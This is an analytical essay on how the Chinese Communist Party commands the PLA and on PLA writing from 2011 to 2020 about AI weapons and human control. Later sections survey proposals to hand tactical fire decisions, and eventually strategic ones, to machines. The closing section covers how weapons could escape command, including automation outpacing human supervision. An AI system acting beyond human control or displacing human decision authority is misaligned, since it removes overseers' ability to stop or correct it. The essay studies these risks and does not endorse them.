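# The Party's Command of the Gun and Chinese Military Writing on Controllable AI Weapons

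## How the Party commands the army and who speaks for it in print

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, belongs to the Chinese Communist Party. Its highest command, the Central Military Commission, is a Party body chaired by Xi Jinping, who also leads the Party. Officials call this the Party's "absolute leadership" of the armed forces, though Mao Zedong's older phrase, "the Party commands the gun," is better known.

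Since the 2010s PLA officers and scholars have also written a great deal about weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and attack targets with some independence. They mostly want these weapons, but they keep insisting that a human must make the final decision to attack. Party control may have less to do with this insistence than one would think, since officers in armies with no Party to obey say much the same, and worry about malfunctions, hacking and blame. Still, a Party that does not let its generals act on their own would probably not let a machine do so. Judging how much the Party matters here requires knowing how its control works from day to day, who is writing, and with what authority.

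### Where the rule came from

In September 1927 Mao led the survivors of a failed uprising to Sanwan, a village in Jiangxi province, where he reorganised them. He put a Party branch in every company and Party committees at the levels above. Until then the Party's organisation had stopped at the regiment, which left it with little control over the soldiers below. The Red Army, the PLA's predecessor, assigned its first political commissars in 1929, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective*. A commissar is an officer who shares authority over a unit with its commander and is responsible for its political reliability.

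In December of that year the Red Army's Fourth Army held a Party congress at Gutian, in Fujian province, and Mao wrote its resolution. According to an official summary in Chongqing Daily (2023), Mao complained of "non-proletarian" ideas among Party members in the army. He held that, besides fighting, the Red Army had to spread propaganda, organise and arm the population, and help set up revolutionary governments and Party organisations.

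Major Yuhan Lim's *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (2026) traces the formal principle of Party command to Gutian. Mao wrote the famous sentence later, on 6 November 1938, in "Problems of War and Strategy": the Party commands the gun, and "the gun must never be allowed to command the ...". In the same text he declared that political power grows out of the barrel of a gun. The South China Morning Post's *China's Communist Party and the military* explains that Mao wanted to keep the army from choosing the Party's leader, as well as to ensure its obedience. The "gun" is a figure of speech for the men who hold it, and Mao's concern was disloyal generals.

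### How Xi renewed it

The rule left open who speaks for the Party. Holly Snape, in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* (2026), notes that between 1981 and Xi's accession in 2012, the Party leader and the commission's chairman were different men for more than a third of the time. From autumn 2002 to 2004, Jiang Zemin remained chairman while Hu Jintao led the Party, even though Jiang was no longer on the Party's Central Committee. Being chairman did not guarantee control of the army either. Jiang had earlier fought a fierce struggle with Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing, half-brothers who, according to the South China Morning Post, controlled the army. Under Hu, the generals who served as vice-chairmen ran much of it.

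In November 2014 Xi brought the army's leaders back to Gutian for a conference on political work and demanded tighter Party control. Around the same time the military press began to promote the "chairman responsibility system", which gives the commission's chairman the final say on all major military matters. In *The Yuan Stops Here* (2015), James Mulvenon found that the phrase first appeared in late October 2014 and was in more than 100 articles on political work within months. Writers contrasted it with a "vice-chairman responsibility system" under Jiang and Hu, implying that both men had been figureheads.

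China's state constitution had contained the chairman responsibility system since 1982, and Snape dates Xi's first move to November 2012, when his new commission wrote the system into its work rules. The Party's constitution, however, omitted it until 2017. That mattered because China formally has two military commissions, one of the Party and one of the state, normally with the same members. After a Party congress picks a new chairman, four to six months pass before the state legislature confirms him in the state post. In a crisis during those months, two men could each have claimed command of the army, a possibility the 2017 amendment removed.

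To enforce the chairman responsibility system, the commission circulated a demand in November 2017 that the army follow Xi's command, answer to his order and "never worry him", as Mulvenon quotes it in *The Cult of Xi and the Rise of the CMC Chairman Responsibility System*. In 2018 it sent six inspection teams to check compliance. According to an official question-and-answer text translated by CSIS, a Washington research institute, regulations of 2020 state that the chairman must "determine all major issues of national defense and military building". In January 2026, when investigations of two senior generals emptied more seats on the commission, PLA Daily accused both men of trampling on the system.

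The work rules on what counts as a major issue are not public, but Snape reconstructs part of them from a Chinese journal article. The chairman must approve troop operations, the appointment and removal of senior officers, military budgets, the commission's meetings and agendas, and every document issued in its name. A vice-chairman needs the chairman's signature to leave Beijing on a troop inspection. The chairman must also approve the research, development and import of major weapons, so a large AI weapons programme should need Xi's approval well before anyone has to decide how its weapons may fire.

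Mulvenon sees the system as mostly about Xi's personal power, and observed in 2015 that Chinese writers had not applied it to wartime command or doctrine. Snape agrees about the power but also takes the system's procedures seriously: lower levels must request instructions and report back, inspectors chase delays, and information offices are supposed to give the chairman selected and verified facts. Later documents support Snape's reading, since they list troop operations among the things the chairman approves. Whether the procedures work is less clear, and Snape concedes that too many requests for instructions can cause backlogs.

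### How an order travels

The chairman decides whether to begin a campaign. His order goes through the commission and its Joint Operations Command Centre, where Xi has taken the title of commander-in-chief, to one of five theatre commands. These regional headquarters, which replaced seven military regions in 2016, direct units from all the services.

The army, navy and air force headquarters are outside the operational chain of command. Pan (2016), in *共軍深化改革對政治工作發展之探討*, a study in a Taiwanese army journal, describes separate chains for operations and administration. Operations run from the Central Military Commission to the theatre commands to the troops, and administration runs from the commission to the services to the troops. The services mainly plan, train and equip, according to the Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. So one headquarters prepares a unit to use a new weapon,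 another sends it into battle, and only the commission has authority over both.

The order also goes to a Party committee at every level, and this is where the PLA differs most from Western armies. Roderick Lee, research director of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, gave one of the fuller public accounts of this system in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress (*January 27 2022 Hearing Transcript*, 2022). He said that a Party committee runs every PLA organisation, from the Eastern Theatre Command down to a single destroyer. Each committee interprets the guidance from above, turns it into tasks for its own unit and passes guidance down. Lee called the committees "Xi Jinping signal amplifiers". The group that has to agree is usually five to nine people.

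The commissar normally serves as secretary of the unit's Party committee, and the commander as his deputy. They have equal authority, and the committee's decisions bind both. The Strategist's *How China commands its 'people's army'* translates the official formula as a division of responsibility among the heads of a unit under the "unified collective leadership" of its Party committee. In practice, they decide together, then the commander runs operations while the commissar handles political work, morale and discipline.

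For a battle plan, T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army paper, gives the sequence:

1. The staff drafts the plan.
2. The Party committee reviews it.
3. The political officer approves it for the Party.
4. The commander gives final approval.

In an American unit the staff drafts and the commander approves, and that is all.

Wartime complicates this because armies create new formations, and any new formation at regiment level or above must form a temporary Party committee. A landing group for an invasion of Taiwan would need one, and so would an escort group of two frigates. A campaign's committee first decides the overall concept, and the staff then writes the plans and defines who may do what. After approving these, the committee is supposed to step back and monitor, intervening only if circumstances change significantly.

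The two officers may not be equal in practice. Yuhan Lim reports that some scholars think commissars have always been secondary to commanders, because commanders and their subordinates outnumber political officers on the committees, but he considers the evidence uncertain. He also warns against picturing the pair as a soldier and a civilian minder. Many commissars began as ordinary company officers, and in March 1988 the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* replaced its captain and directed the fighting against Vietnamese forces at Johnson South Reef.

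### What a commander may decide alone

A commander doesn't need a vote on anything the committee has already delegated. Lee gave the example of a Chinese warship shadowing an American one in the South China Sea. If the committee has done its job, it will already have decided what the ship can and cannot do, who on board is responsible for what, and what procedure to follow if something unplanned happens. Within those limits, the ship can operate with very little further guidance.

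Outside them the committee is supposed to meet again, and scattered members can meet remotely. If there is no time, the leader on the scene can decide and settle the consequences with the committee after the emergency. T2COM describes the same exception and says either the commander or the political officer can make the decision, which the committee reviews later. Yuhan Lim mentions only the commander.

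In these accounts, the exception depends on the circumstances, not on the type of decision. They describe no list of actions a commander may take, such as returning fire, or may not take, such as crossing the border. Much therefore depends on the officer's willingness to act on his own judgment, because, as Lim points out, the definition of an emergency is vague. A commander who misjudges the situation has to explain himself to a committee whose secretary reports on his loyalty.

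T2COM's evidence for the emergency rule is an article in a Chinese military encyclopaedia from the 1990s. Despite the source's age, the rule probably still holds, because Lim (2024), in a University of Tokyo working paper, finds that Xi rebuilt the PLA's fighting commands but left its committees and commissars largely as they were.

Command seems to be tighter in practice than under the rules. A Chinese naval officer who attended the 2016 Rim of the Pacific exercise complained in print of the PLA's "nanny command style". Lee cites him, and adds that senior officers crowded onto small formations so often that the navy had to forbid them to embark on ships sailing alone. The theatre commands and the commission can also "skip echelon", bypassing the headquarters in between to give orders directly to a tactical unit. The Southern Theatre Command's operations centre has live video from ships on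 patrol. Mulvenon, who testified at the same hearing, used the phrase "10,000-mile screwdriver" to describe how the navy's former chief Wu Shengli could appear on a screen aboard a ship off the Horn of Africa and tell the crew what to do.

Lee attributes this to a lack of confidence. He said that Xi and the PLA's leaders do not exactly distrust their people, but doubt that they will perform well when needed. Xi therefore uses several overlapping methods to control the army. He handles some priorities himself, appoints officers he trusts, and relies on the Party committees for everything else, as a kind of collective "trusted agent". Of the 57 officers whom Xi had promoted to full general or admiral, 17 could have met him earlier in Fujian, Zhejiang or Shanghai, but Lee drew no strong conclusion from this without a comparison to earlier leaders. He also said that outsiders cannot realistically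 gauge how much autonomy a given committee has. He found gaps as well, including the lack of a visible body to run joint nuclear operations.

American military analysts wrote much of this to find weaknesses they could exploit, and they may overstate the delays, but the basic pattern is clear enough. Superiors who watch a destroyer by video will probably want to watch an armed drone as well. But the Party already lets a ship act alone within limits that a committee set beforehand, and nothing in that procedure obviously rules out doing the same with a weapon. As for the committee's own work, Lee told the commission that the PLA has decision aids and automated data processing, but that a group of people still makes the decisions.

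### The words for AI weapons

The PLA's term for building AI into weapons, command and all other military work is *intelligentization*. It follows two earlier drives, mechanisation (engines and armour) and "informatisation" (networks and data). According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, AI is central to Xi's plans to basically complete the PLA's modernisation by 2035 and build a "world-class" military by mid-century.

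An *intelligentized weapon* uses AI to find, identify, track or attack targets with some independence. A working group at Tsinghua University in Beijing published a recent definition in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The group included two professors from the National University of Defence Technology and two retired officers formerly at the National Defence University. *Interim Findings* describes "intelligent weapons" as having a certain level of autonomous decision-making, target recognition, tracking and attack, and adds that humans should keep the ability to intervene when such weapons reach higher levels of autonomy. It is fairly common in this literature for definitions to include requirements like this one, which readers can easily mistake for descriptions of the weapons themselves.

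Of the terms Chinese writers use, *controllable* is the most common and the least defined. In the CISS glossary it means that humans can direct, supervise, evaluate, intervene in, suspend or terminate what an AI system does, and that a human is ultimately responsible. In other texts it means less, sometimes only that someone can switch the system off.

*Decision authority* is the right to make a binding choice, such as whether to open fire. A computer that ranks targets and recommends one has no decision authority if an officer still has to pick. In the glossary's entry for a decision point, the decision-maker is a human commander who receives an order, works out what his superior intends, judges the situation and decides what his troops will do. Under the entry for "operation authorization", however, humans can grant an AI system the authority to make decisions and take actions within a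 defined scope, under supervision. So even among people close to the PLA, "humans decide" can mean either that a human approves each shot or that a human approved the rules for shooting.

Three phrases, common in English and Chinese writing alike, separate these cases. The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding and attacking.

- **Human in the loop:** a human approves each attack. A drone spots a missile launcher and sends back the picture, and it cannot fire until an operator confirms.
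- **Human on the loop:** the weapon attacks by itself while a human supervises and can intervene. A ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles automatically, and an officer watches the screen with a hand near the stop control.
- **Human out of the loop:** a human has no part once the system is started. A crew launches a drone towards a stretch of coast, where it circles until it detects a radar and dives on it, and nobody can call it back.

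The phrases describe how people use a weapon as much as how engineers built it. The same drone can wait for approval on one mission and attack without it on the next if someone changes a setting. The middle arrangement, on the loop, is also the hardest to pin down, because an officer may be supervising a weapon he can't stop. If the gun needs two seconds to fire and the officer needs five to understand the screen, he can't intervene in time.

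### Who is speaking

Most of what outsiders know about Chinese thinking on these weapons comes from articles, which differ greatly in weight. Binding documents, such as the Party constitution, regulations like those of 2020, and the commission's orders, carry the most weight, but many are secret. Outsiders know some rules, such as the commission's work rules, only because an officer quoted them in a journal.

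PLA Daily is the commission's own newspaper, and the form of an article in it indicates how authoritative it is. Editorials express the leadership's views. Unsigned articles by a "staff commentator" do too, with slightly less authority, and Mulvenon ranks them above anything with a named author. A front-page staff commentator article in January 2015 gave the fullest early account of the chairman responsibility system. The length of a series can also indicate the leadership's priorities. The Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* interpreted an unusually long, 26-part PLA Daily series on corruption this way.

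Nearly all the writing on AI weapons consists of signed articles, which carry less authority. Many appear on the paper's theory pages. Editors have authorised them, so they stay within what an officer may say in public, but no unit has to act on them. They can be quite critical. The complaint about nanny command appeared in the navy's own newspaper, and Lee notes that the PLA press openly prints officers' views on what is wrong and how to fix it. A signed article stating that humans must keep the decision to fire shows that the view is acceptable and perhaps fashionable, but not that any Chinese weapon works that way. A dozen such articles by different authors over several years are better evidence than one, but they are still only evidence of opinion.

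The author's employer also matters, and English-language accounts often confuse three institutions with similar names. The Academy of Military Science is the PLA's leading institute for military theory and research, and it helps write doctrine. It also maintains the canon of Party military texts, and with the Party's history institute it edited the collection that includes Mao's Gutian resolution. The National Defence University, in Beijing, educates senior officers. The National University of Defence Technology, in Changsha, trains engineers and develops technology, including supercomputers and unmanned systems. The first two have each published a book called *The Science of Military Strategy*, so a title does not always identify the source. An academy theorist writing about command and a Changsha engineer writing about the reliability of algorithms may both call for "human control" but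 have quite different concerns, so the author's institution, where known, belongs next to the name.

The Tsinghua glossary stands outside this hierarchy. Tsinghua is a civilian university, and the working group wrote partly for foreigners, matching Chinese military usage to English terms. The glossary is useful because serving PLA academics put their names to it. But it states that "meaningful human control", the phrase foreign diplomats and campaigners use most, is not an official Chinese military term. The working group offers only its own understanding of the phrase, which is that a human confirms at critical points, such as during target verification and just before the strike.

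## 2011 to 2020: Dividing decisions between commanders and machines

The Tsinghua working group wanted a human to confirm the target before a strike. The PLA's first official definition of an AI weapon, published in 2011 in the dictionary *People's Liberation Army Military Terminology*, mentioned nobody who approves an attack or can stop it. The bibliography of *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs* lists the dictionary's compiler as a terminology committee for the whole armed forces, which gives the definition more weight than any signed article. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) translates the definition as a weapon that uses AI "to pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically". Such a weapon often combines systems for collecting information, storing knowledge, assisting decisions and carrying out the mission.

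The omission alone doesn't prove much. A dictionary can define a torpedo without mentioning the captain who orders the launch. The compilers probably had in mind an older kind of AI, in which engineers write down expert knowledge as rules, and a system that assists decisions presumably has a human user. But the word "automatically" covers both a ship's gun that fires while an officer watches and a drone that nobody can recall. Officers who later wrote about human control had no official wording to repeat. The US Defense Department regulates autonomous functions in weapons through Directive 3000.09, and in 2020 Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent.

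Kania also noticed that Chinese military writers discuss "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" more often than "autonomous weapons". She thinks the difference is subtle but may matter, because it emphasizes how intelligent the weapon is. Writers who call a weapon intelligent can discuss how well it finds targets without mentioning the human, but if they call it autonomous, they have to explain what is left for the human to do.

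### Why the question became urgent

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to check them all, and strong players rely partly on intuition, as good generals are also thought to do.

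The PLA soon had its own results. *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示* (Hsieh Yu-lin, 2020), a study in a Taiwanese air force journal, reports that the AI system CASIA-Prophet 1.0 won two war-game contests against human opponents in September and December 2017. War games, like Go, have fixed rules and a clear winner, so the wins are weak evidence of how a machine would command in a real war. But they made it harder to assume that computers would only ever do calculations for commanders.

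In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. The plan, as quoted in Huanqiu (2018), cited increasingly complex national security and international competition as its justification. Its military clause called for AI to support command decision-making, simulations of war and defence equipment. The word "support" suggests that someone other than the AI makes the decisions, but the clause did not make this explicit.

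At the Party congress that October, Xi called on the armed forces to speed up military intelligentization. Kania treats his remarks as authoritative guidance but adds that by 2020 the Central Military Commission had released no policy or strategy that formally set out its plans. Officers therefore had no public document specifying which decisions a machine could make.

The subject quickly became respectable. In October 2018 the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing with more than 500 delegates, put AI and the changing form of war on its agenda for the first time. The defence white paper of July 2019 said that intelligentized warfare was on the horizon.

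An early answer came within six weeks of Xi's speech, on 29 November 2017, when the Party's news website carried Zhang Fengpo's article "Military AI must give prominence to the human role". The article clearly involves the Party, since Hsieh uses it as the source for Xi's instruction to speed up. However, the title doesn't specify at what level of command humans should be prominent, or why. A "prominent" human could be one who approves every shot, or one who sets the aims of a campaign and leaves the shooting to machines. The article is good evidence that the human role was a theme from the start and was treated on the Party's own website as compatible with going faster, but it is weak evidence for any particular rule about weapons.

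### What each side does best

In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2020), Iida Masafumi, a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, groups the proposals of the next few years under the name "human-machine collaborative decision-making". The paper draws largely on PLA Daily and similar publications. The Chinese writers had not settled on a term, and some wrote of "joint" decisions and others of "mixed" ones.

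In the basic scheme, machines collect and sort sensor data, calculate how the situation may develop, rank emergencies by urgency and propose a course of action. The commander chooses the aim, judges the enemy's intentions and makes the decision.

Dong Jianmin argued in China National Defence Daily in 2019 that battlefield information would change too fast and in too great a volume for the brain to process, so a commander relying on himself would decide too late. Dong concluded that the vertical chain from high command down to the units would no longer work. He wanted a system that analyses the latest situation and prompts the commander to decide. Xu Chunlei and two co-authors went a little further in January 2020, writing that existing command systems are tools outside the commander's brain and that future ones would be extensions of it. If they were right, it would become difficult to distinguish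 the machine's advice from the officer's judgment.

Hsieh's summary of PLA writing includes a list of human and machine strengths and weaknesses from a PLA Daily article of November 2018. Humans are good at reasoning, planning and judgment, but they get frightened and tired. Machines learn well, strike fast and precisely, and can lie hidden for very long periods, but they depend on algorithms, are complicated to deploy and only passively follow orders. It is odd to count passive obedience as a weakness in an army whose leaders demand obedience above almost everything else. The article's author evidently wanted machines to show some initiative, as the navy's critics of "nanny command" wanted ships' captains to do.

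PLA writers derived from such lists the principle that humans lead and machines assist. Hsieh illustrates it with a raid. An intelligentized weapon covertly approaches a target, monitors it and strikes, or lies in wait for an opportunity. If the target is unsuitable for a direct strike, the weapon sends its information to the command centre, which directs other forces to attack. In this example, the weapon appears to determine whether the target is suitable. The humans lead by planning the raid, so "human-led" can describe an attack that no human approved at the time.

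In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a report for the American research organisation CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) surveyed 52 articles by Chinese writers. The articles date from October 2017, the month of Xi's speech, to December 2020. Most of the writers kept humans in command, while a minority expected machines to take over. Iida similarly found a "firmly entrenched" view that humans should have the final say at high levels of command, but no consensus on how to divide other decisions between humans and machines. The two studies are not fully independent, because they cover almost the same years and the same kind of writing.

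### An academy proposal, level by level

Three researchers at the Academy of Military Science published the most specific proposal in PLA Daily on 18 April 2019. Iida's English text gives the lead author's name as Yuan Yun, probably a misreading of Yuan Yi. The researchers asked at which levels of war humans or machines should decide, using the usual military division into tactics (single fights), campaigns (series of operations) and strategy (the war as a whole). Iida summarises their answer as follows.

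| Level | Decisions at stake | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Choosing targets, permitting attacks | AI increasingly, with command authority in air, missile and network defence; humans in politically sensitive, special or complex cases |
| Campaign | Planning, assigning tasks, choosing targets, allocating resources | Humans, who may transfer part of this authority to AI |
| Strategic | Personnel, when to start and stop fighting, weapons that can cause mass casualties | Humans, with AI in an auxiliary role |

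Yuan and his co-authors based the first row on speed. They observed that AI reacts far faster than people and that armies were already transferring tactical authority to it at an accelerating pace. They wanted to avoid failures caused by slow human reactions. At the campaign level, they expected AI to save resources and shorten planning.

Permission to open fire was therefore among the first things these authors would hand over, although outsiders tend to think an army would give it up last. They insisted that humans keep final decision authority only over strategy. Their scheme resembles the limits that a Party committee sets in advance for a destroyer. It is also a step towards the arrangement PLA writers discussed after 2020, in which a few people supervise many weapons.

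Such a transfer is easiest to justify in missile defence, where the target is another machine and the crew has only seconds to react and may be killed while waiting for approval. Guns that shoot down missiles are not very controversial in any navy. Yuan's argument is harder to accept for attacks on people, and Iida's summary does not confine the transfer to defence.

Much also depends on how broadly officers interpret the exceptions. A Chinese destroyer shadowing an American one is a tactical encounter that can have strategic consequences, and nearly any clash around Taiwan would be politically sensitive. A broad interpretation would leave humans with most of the decisions that matter in a crisis. But someone would have to declare a situation sensitive and take authority back from the machine, which was given that authority because people were too slow. In Iida's account, no officer or committee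 is named to do this. A political commissar would seem an obvious candidate.

Yuan and his colleagues held that humans must keep the final decision on strategy even if AI improves rapidly. For tactics, they gave authority to whichever performed better, human or machine, but they did not apply that test to strategy. Iida does not report why.

Party control is one possible explanation, because the strategic decisions on the list overlap with those that Snape found reserved for the chairman, who must approve troop operations and senior appointments. But presidents and cabinets in other countries also decide when to start wars and whether to use nuclear weapons, so the overlap would exist without a Communist Party. Iida's summary does not mention the Party.

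### Three arguments for the human commander

Two PLA Daily pages from the summer of 2019 contain fuller reasoning, and the authors defend human command on quite different grounds.

Yang Yaohui (2019), writing on 20 June, described a force in which one network connects soldiers, sensors, weapons and computers. Every level of the force could see the information, so it would no longer collect at the top. The individual machines would not need to be very intelligent. Yang wrote that computers could simulate about 25,000 human neurons, compared with 100 billion in an adult brain. He likened the machines to fish in a shoal, which follow a few simple rules and move together without a leader.

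Above them, a "cloud brain" would advise all levels of command. It could test many possibilities quickly and, like AlphaGo, suggest moves the commander had not expected. Humans would contribute reasoning and on-the-spot decisions in emergencies, and machines would contribute speed, precision and the ability to repeat an experiment as often as needed. The commander decides, then, because he is better at dealing with surprises.

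Yang and Yuan disagree here more than it may appear. Yuan gives the most urgent decisions to machines because machines are fast, while Yang gives emergencies to humans because humans can cope with the unforeseen. Both seem right about some cases. A missile of a familiar type leaves no time for thought but needs little, whereas an airliner straying into a battle needs a good deal. Neither division of labour deals with the hard case of something unfamiliar that arrives in ten seconds.

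Yang's article does not mention the Party, although his design would affect it. He expected units to form as the network connected them and command relationships to shift with the flow of information. It is not obvious how a temporary Party committee would convene, agree on a plan and define everyone's authority for a unit that might exist for only a few hours.

Two weeks later, in PLA Daily on 4 July 2019, Ma Rongsheng gave a more ideological answer. He complained that people were exaggerating what AI could do, and wrote that the use of drones in recent local wars was still far from true intelligentized warfare. He did expect fights between machines to largely replace fights between people, with weapons coordinating and deciding by themselves, but he held that humans would remain the "subject" of war and its most active element. He quoted Engels as saying that people, not guns, win battles,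 because a gun cannot move without a brave heart and a strong hand. Mao had made much the same point in *On Protracted War* in 1938, calling weapons important but people decisive.

Ma then explained how both things could be true. He wrote that using intelligentized weapons does not reduce the human role, because it transfers some human functions into the weapon, which extends the brain as older weapons extended the arm. This preserves the doctrine, but only by treating a weapon's choice of target as a human function in material form. A drone that selects and kills by itself would then still count as human action, and humans would remain decisive even if they decided nothing at the time of the attack. Ma was writing about war in general and did not assign decisions to a level of command or require anyone to approve an attack.

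He mentioned the Party several times but left out its command of the army. He cited the 2017 Party congress on intelligentization and on modernising military theory, wanted Marxist military theory to guide research, and listed unshakeable political conviction among the things a smart weapon cannot replace. He wanted soldiers to still believe in something, but he did not discuss whom the weapons would obey.

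On the same page, Zhang Xuehui wrote about how commanders judge the situation in joint operations, a subject that belongs mainly to the campaign and strategic levels. He accepted that AI had greatly improved automated analysis, but argued that however far computers and decision aids develop, they cannot ultimately replace people. Following Clausewitz, he argued that war differs from engineering because it is waged against a living opponent who reacts.

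Zhang's example is the American landing at Incheon, behind North Korean lines, in September 1950. The Chinese staff officer Lei Yingfu and his colleagues predicted it by analysing the changing balance of forces, which a computer could have done, but also by taking into account that General MacArthur liked to take risks. Zhang thought simulation alone would hardly have produced this prediction.

Incheon is a good example of what human judgment can add, but a poor basis for claiming that this will remain true "however far computers develop". A commander's past decisions reveal his taste for risk, and a machine could learn from them. Incheon also shows only that one group of people guessed correctly. A fair comparison would include the occasions when staff officers misread an enemy general's character, which Zhang did not count.

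Zhang's article presents the Party as a successful commander. In March 1947 the Nationalists attacked the Communist base in northern Shaanxi with 250,000 men, against some 17,000 Communist field troops and three local brigades. The Party leadership under Mao judged that terrain and popular support favoured its side, prepared to give up its capital, Yan'an, if necessary, and set out to exhaust the enemy in the hills. Zhang used the story to show that sound judgment starts from facts. He did not add that such judgments belong to the Party, though the story could easily have supported that lesson.

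### Would machines take over?

Some PLA writers thought this division of labour was temporary. Li Minghai of the National Defence University set out the possibility in PLA Daily in January 2019, describing three forms of "intelligentized decision":

- **Human-machine decisions:** people make the high-level choices that require some artistry, and machines process the data.
- **Cloud-brain decisions:** a network connects scattered units, plays a central part in command and control, and reorganises itself after a cyberattack.
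- **Neural-network decisions:** AI with a deeper awareness of itself makes strategic decisions with no human involvement.

Li made the last form conditional on further advances in neural networks. It still reverses Yuan's proposal, which kept strategy for humans whatever happened. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found other writers who expected machines to take over, one of whom cited AlphaGo, whose wins had recently shown how quickly machines can overtake human players. On this reasoning, if humans command because they are better at it, they should stop once machines are better.

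Some statements resemble this view but do not express it. An article in PLA Daily of 11 February 2020 contrasted the old "human in the loop" war with a new "data in the loop" one, and called for humans to become auxiliaries. It was discussing cleaning data, searching for information and recognising patterns, which occupy many analysts. An officer could accept all of this and still want a human to approve every attack. Similarly, when Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao wrote in 2019 that humans and machines would change from master and servant into partners, they were describing cooperation, though partnership presumably gives the machine some say.

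Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces defended human command in April 2019, arguing that AI is a product of human wisdom and cannot surpass human creativity, thought or flexibility. Wang concluded that people would remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare". Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that other writers also cited human creativity, as well as ethical objections and the doctrine that humans are the decisive factor in war.

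The appeal to creativity was the weakest of these replies even at the time. Seven weeks after Wang's article, Yang cited AlphaGo in the same newspaper as a model for giving commanders ideas they would not have had. The fact that people built a machine also doesn't limit what it can do, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and its programmers could not have. The doctrine of the decisive human, by contrast, cannot be refuted, because Ma's version would still hold if combat were completely automated. For the same reason, it gives no commander a right to approve or stop an attack.

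The ethical reply is stronger because it does not assume that machines choose targets badly. Hsieh notes the concern that the law of war was written for human combatants, and that it is unclear who would be responsible if a defective weapon attacked the wrong target. That question would remain even if a machine chose targets more accurately than any officer. But responsibility requires only a person who answers for the weapon, and this could be the officer who launched it hours earlier. The case for human approval of each strike needs a further argument, for instance that nobody can fairly answer for a choice he had no chance to prevent.

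Yang, Ma and Zhang Xuehui did not argue that a machine making strategic decisions would break the rule that the Party commands the gun, although an officer could have used that argument to try to end the debate. Iida attributes it to no one in his discussion of command. It may have seemed too obvious to state, but the Central Military Commission's own newspaper had printed Li's prediction of strategic decisions without humans. Its editors probably would not have printed it if they had considered the idea an attack on the Party's absolute leadership. In these years they seem to have treated the division of decisions between commanders and machines as a professional question on which officers could differ.

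Iida suggests that PLA writers disagreed about how revolutionary intelligentized warfare would be because they expected AI to develop at different speeds. Those expectations probably also explain much of their disagreement about command. Writers who expected AI only to improve calculation could easily assume that commanders would stay in charge. By May 2020, another contributor to PLA Daily was warning that human supervision might weaken or disappear, from tactics up to strategy.

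## 2019 to 2020: How weapons might escape command

The warning of May 2020 came from Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei, whose article "Managing the risks of intelligentization" appeared in PLA Daily on the 7th. The newspaper printed no institution beside their names. The writers of 2019 had mostly asked whether a commander or a machine would make the better decision. Xu and Yang asked what could go wrong once armies let machines decide, and they listed five risks:

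- **Competition:** states adopt AI they can't yet rely on, for fear of falling behind.
- **Reliability:** AI systems fail in a complex and fast-changing war, especially when an enemy interferes with them.
- **Autonomy:** human supervision weakens or disappears, from tactics up to strategy.
- **Diversification:** cheap unmanned weapons of many kinds make it easier to start a war, including by mistake.
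- **Spread:** the technology, which is mostly software, reaches terrorists.

Reliability and autonomy are the risks that concern a weapon escaping its owner's control. A cheap swarm that makes a government more willing to go to war may still obey every order, and a terrorist's drone obeys the terrorist. Diversification, however, affects control of the war as a whole. Xu and Yang noted that underwater drones, aircraft in near space and software in computer networks blur the line between scouting and attacking. A rival may therefore mistake a scout for the opening attack, leaving the commander in a war he did not order even though the weapon followed its orders.

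Others in the PLA had written about such dangers before Xu and Yang. Kania cites a January 2019 article in which Luo Xi of the Academy of Military Science and Liao Junjun of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, discussed the security risks of intelligentized war.

### Why armies would take the risk

Xu and Yang thought that AI was not yet good enough to guarantee stable and predictable weapons. They expected states to press ahead anyway, because AI promised a strategic advantage and no great power dared fall behind its rivals. They called this a prisoner's dilemma, a term from game theory. A state that rushes AI weapons into service can get ahead if its rival holds back, and avoids falling behind if its rival rushes too. Both therefore rush, and both end up worse off than if they had held back, with dangerous weapons and no advantage.

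The comparison holds only if each side gains by rushing whatever its rival does, and that depends on who suffers when a weapon fails. If the weapon mostly endangers the army that owns it, for instance by shooting down that army's aircraft, self-interest is reason enough to refuse it, even when the rival has one. The dilemma is real where one side gets the benefit and both bear the danger, as with an accidental war. The comparison therefore explains why two rivals would both speed up their decisions better than it explains why either would buy weapons that don't work.

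According to *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025), the PLA National Defence University's 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future war.

### Too fast to supervise

"Loss of control" had no settled meaning in this debate, and Chinese writers still had no definition of it for AI in 2025, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* by CISS, the Tsinghua centre behind the glossary of military terms. CISS's own account covers both something that stops working according to its rules or to people's wishes and people losing the ability to steer it. Either can happen without the other. A drone that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher has gone wrong, although its operator may still be able to call it back. A missile may fly exactly where its crew aimed it even though nobody can recall it.

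Speed takes away human control. Xu and Yang imagined a fully automated battlefield where, as soon as war breaks out, AI selects targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers and plans rapid, precise strikes. When one side decides faster, the other has less time to respond, so each side fears losing its weapons before it can use them and is more tempted to strike first. Xu and Yang saw this as a serious threat to strategic stability, the condition in which rivals have little reason to start a war. They added that a strategic misjudgment by an automated system could be devastating.

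Up to that last point, no weapon in their scenario needs to malfunction. Human supervision disappears because waiting for a human costs too much.

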